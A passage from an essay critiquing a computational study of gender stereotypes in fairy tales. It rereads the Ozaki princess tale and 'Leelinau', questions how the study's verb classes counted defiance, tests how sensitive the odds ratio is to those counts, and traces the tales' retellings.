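This ending is harder to judge. One reader could see a young woman, "radiant with joy", escaping a forced marriage. Another could see a warning to girls who neglect their duties and talk to spirits. A third might think the warning is for parents who don't listen when a daughter says no. The title calls Leelinau "lost", which she is only from her parents' point of view. Careful readers might well disagree about the ending, and their disagreement would be worth keeping.

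On balance, the princess's defiance looks like independence, and Leelinau's could be either independence or a warning. Neither woman fits the stereotype of the submissive daughter. But Lieberman might reply that both women can only refuse and disappear while the men travel, and that the princess attracts everyone's interest by being beautiful behind a screen.

### Did the software count these scenes?

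Reading the tales also raises doubts about the number. The study's class for defying authority contains seven verbs: depose, disobey, oppose, rebel, remonstrate, resist and usurp. In Ozaki's version, the princess repeatedly refuses, but she does nothing that any of these verbs describes. The study puts "refuse" in a different class, authority, with verbs such as "forbid" and "rule", and treats that class as stereotypically male. If the dataset uses Ozaki's wording, the study's own example of a defiant heroine probably added nothing to the count of defiance.

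Early in the tale, the princess's father tells the knights that he can't insist on "her obeying him". The software also records events that characters only imagine, so it may even have counted this as the princess obeying her father.

"Leelinau" does contain one of the seven verbs, "resist". Her parents suspect that a spirit has put her under a charm that she "had not the power to resist". A program that looks for "resist" and its subject could count this as an act of defiance by Leelinau, although the sentence describes her as unable to resist. Her actual refusals use "declined" and "refused", which again belong to the authority class.

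One such mistake wouldn't matter much. The odds ratio of 6.7 is based on roughly fifteen events for female characters, and removing one would lower it to about 6.3. If five of the fifteen were mistakes, it would be about 4.5, but moving refusals of marriage into the class might raise it a good deal. To find out, a researcher would have to read all 21 passages, which would take an afternoon, then search the corpus for refusals and count again.

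The two tales are also weaker evidence about different cultures than they seem. Toro Isaza and colleagues present the plot as one that occurs across cultures, but both versions are English retellings for a popular audience. Ozaki wrote that the stories were not literal translations and were meant more for young readers in the West than for students of folklore. According to the preface of the other collection, *The Indian Fairy Book* (1869), its editor, Cornelius Mathews, "re-interpreted and developed" versions by the ethnographer Henry Schoolcraft.

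The story of Leelinau goes back at least one step further. Sleeping Bear Press' *The Legend of Leelanau* credits it to Jane Johnston Schoolcraft, whose mother was Ojibwe. The publisher's modern retelling features a free-spirited girl who climbs trees and escapes her chores. Each retelling could have made her more or less defiant, so a researcher who wants to know what Ojibwe storytellers thought of disobedient daughters would have to start from the earliest version.

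### Writing up the result

A short statement of the finding can include all of this without becoming vague. It should give the size of the gap and its uncertainty, the baseline, the explanations that someone has checked, what reading showed, and the value judgment behind the verdict. For defying authority, it might go like this:

In 278 fairy tales, most of them from northern Europe, defying authority made up a larger share of female characters' events than of male characters' (odds ratio 6.7, 95% interval 2.2 to 24.4). There were only 21 such events, and the result would probably survive the milder of the two usual corrections for running many tests but not the stricter one. The baseline is equal odds for both genders, not how real daughters behave. Male characters have more events overall, but the odds ratio accounts for that. Misread verbs might explain part of the gap. In the two tales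 the researchers cite, the heroines refuse unwanted marriages, and neither tale clearly punishes them for it, though both end with parents losing a daughter. We think children's stories should let girls act on their own judgment. By that standard, we would not call this gap a bias against girls unless reading the other tales showed that they usually punish such heroines.
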